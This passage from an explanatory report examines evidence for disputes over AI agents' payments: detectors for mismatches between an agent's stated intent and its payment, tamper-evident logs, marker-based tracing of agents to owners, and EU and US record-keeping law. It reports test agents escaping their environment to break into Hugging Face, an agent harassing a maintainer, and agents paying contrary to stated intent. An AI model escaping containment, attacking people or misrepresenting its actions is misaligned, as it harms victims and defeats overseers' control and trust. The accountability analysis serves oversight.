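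Srivastava and Paul also show why it helps to combine records. One type of fraud in their benchmark is a mismatch between what the agent says it intends to do and the payment it makes. A language model given only the agent's reasoning caught 5% of these cases, and pattern rules caught 19%. Neither had access to the payment data, which contained the contradiction. The full set of detectors, which also checked payments, flagged 59%, while wrongly flagging 6.5% of normal sessions.

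That is a likelihood ratio of about 9, which is useful but not enough to accuse anyone. If 1% of sessions contained a mismatch, only about 8% of the flagged sessions would have one. The 59% is a rough figure because the benchmark's traffic is synthetic and it had only 46 test sessions of this type. The benchmark also measures mismatches with the agent's stated intention, not the user's. An agent that misread "don't buy it", said it would buy the shirt, and then bought it would pass the check.

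### Who keeps the record

The provider is the obvious party to keep most of these fields, but it has a financial stake in the outcome. It could lose the log, hand over only part of it, or rerun the agent with a newer model that behaves better. The user has a similar conflict of interest over their own copy of the chat.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, calls ordinary application logs "nearly worthless in a dispute" because companies can change them and they are often incomplete. His proposed system sits between the agent and its tools and logs every decision to allow or block a call. The tools accept requests only through it, so an agent can't act without leaving an entry. An outside service regularly timestamps the log's fingerprints.

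Racioppi acknowledges that the company running the system could still suppress entries before the next timestamp. Timestamping more often, or having a second party co-sign the log, would reduce this risk. The system is still under construction, and he reports no test results. Its log would need to include the user's original message and the full context, because a complete list of tool calls wouldn't show why the agent made them.

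If the user received a signed copy of the instruction and any approval as soon as the task started, later omissions would be easier to prove. When someone files a dispute, the provider should have to preserve the full record, and an independent examiner should supervise any reruns.

If the provider can't produce a record it should have kept, that is evidence too. Suppose, for illustration, that providers lose the log in 30% of cases where it would count against them and 10% of cases where it would help them. A missing log then triples the odds that it would have counted against the provider. If missing records didn't count against providers at all, a provider could do better by keeping poor records.

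Keeping everything creates a privacy problem. The agent's context may include years of messages, medical appointments and emails from people who never agreed to share them with a bank. The shop doesn't need any of this to answer a complaint about a shirt. The bank could start with the instruction and the approval, and let an examiner see the rest only if the dispute depends on it.

Racioppi would replace sensitive values in the log with fingerprints. In a dispute, someone can reveal the original value and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. The system should mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, or someone could find out a price by trying every likely amount. The method also works only if somebody kept the original, so a fingerprint of "don't buy it" is useless if the provider and the user have both deleted the message.

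Keeping records for longer preserves more evidence but gives users less privacy. Cardholders usually have 120 days to dispute a charge, so deleting records after 90 days would destroy evidence too early. Six months covers that deadline, but not a slow court case or a comparison with the user's approvals from a year earlier. A provider could delete most of the context after six months and keep the instructions and approvals for longer, since these are short and useful in almost every dispute.

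### Tracing an agent to its owner

Sometimes nobody knows whose records to ask for. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test, but Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked had the same problem until its operator came forward.

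Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find the account behind an agent that uses a model hosted by another company:

1. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker in something the agent will read. It could be a made-up reference code in a customer service message.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it.
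3. Companies that host models search their logs from around that time for the marker.
4. A company that finds a match identifies the account, then acts on it or gives the result to the investigator.

In Chocron and colleagues' tests with conversations, the exact codes always led to the right session if nothing had filtered the text first. An owner who wants to hide can remove or rewrite such codes, so the team also tested combinations of less obvious features, such as the tone and topic of a message. With five features per conversation, they recovered 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. When an adversary knew the list of possible features and rewrote any it found, recovery fell to 19%.

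Even a small false-match rate is a problem in a large search. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active at the time, a 1.5% rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but missed 21% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list of candidates that someone should review before anyone acts on it.

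The method also depends on the agent still being active and on the hosting company being honest. It can't trace a model that someone runs on their own computer. Most importantly, finding the account doesn't show what its owner authorised. If the method had led to MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator could still have denied ordering the attack.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't apply yet and probably won't cover most shopping agents. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works. The stated purposes don't include settling disputes with customers.

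The EU postponed these duties in 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, from a law firm, reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
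| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that buys shirts doesn't obviously fit either group, although one that screens job applicants would.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves most of the log's contents open. Article 12 lists specific fields, such as the times of each use and the people who checked the results, only for certain biometric identification systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Technical standards could add detail, but by October the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

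*Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), by the security company FireTail, reports that Article 26(6) requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A log could meet this rule without containing the user's original words.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that it would make large online platforms give users' agents access on the same terms as the users themselves. Agent providers would have to register with the FTC, and their agents would have to follow users' instructions and keep auditable records in real time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for verifying delegation and auditing agents' actions.

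Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published in June, would give users the records of an agent's actions on request, which would help when a provider doesn't want to hand over the log. But a record of actions could list a search, a page visit and an order, and omit the instruction not to buy. The draft would also forbid an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. This could help with cases like the invoice payment, if a different company ran the finance agent.

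The draft makes an exception for records that the user has told the agent to delete. This protects privacy, but a dishonest user could delete an approval and then deny giving it. Keeping a fingerprint of the deleted entry and the time of the deletion would at least show that an entry was deleted. The user may have had an innocent reason to delete it, so the deletion shouldn't count as proof that they lied.

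According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not determine who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation, or when an agent can legally bind its user. Luitel also points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the provider, the retailer and the payment service. The bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm wrote its analysis. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

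### How wrong labels distort incident statistics

Researchers who count AI incidents rely on how other people labelled those incidents. If a bank refuses a refund because the user gave the agent their card, it may record the order as authorised. Researchers using that record would miss the agent's failure, even if the log showed that the agent ignored a ban. A provider that closes the complaint as "user error" would hide the failure too.

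The opposite mistake is to call a confused agent "rogue". Suppose 1,000 disputes include 400 misreadings and 50 cases of misalignment. Investigators label 10% of the misreadings "rogue AI" and half of the misalignment cases "user error". They will report 65 cases of rogue AI, 40 of which will be misreadings. Because 65 is close to the true 50, nobody would notice the problem from the count alone. A developer who studied those 65 cases to learn what misalignment looks like would mostly be studying misreadings.

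Incident databases add their own bias. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that many draw heavily on news stories, which favour novel or emotive cases. An agent that destroys a company's database is more likely to make the news than one that buys an unwanted shirt. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that sensational stories about AI make later, genuine cases of misalignment less credible.

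To avoid exaggeration, Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their classifier to choose "mundane error" when in doubt. This is sensible for social media posts, but it probably undercounts misalignment by capable agents, which may misbehave when they have a plausible excuse. The scores also involve judgement. When two experts scored 52 of the posts, their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

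The paper's highest-scoring incident, at eight out of nine, was the attack on the matplotlib maintainer by the agent MJ Rathbun. The paper describes the agent as acting outside its deployer's intentions, but the operator's denial is unverified. If the denial is false, the highest-scoring incident is a case of a person using an agent to harass someone and then lying about it.

It would help to record who paid separately from what happened, and to allow "undetermined" as an answer. Investigators could also report probabilities. The worked example would then add 0.76 to the count of false denials and 0.17 to the count of manipulation cases, instead of adding 1 to the count of false denials. The accuracy of the totals would depend on these probabilities, so investigators would need to check their estimates against cases where the truth later came out.
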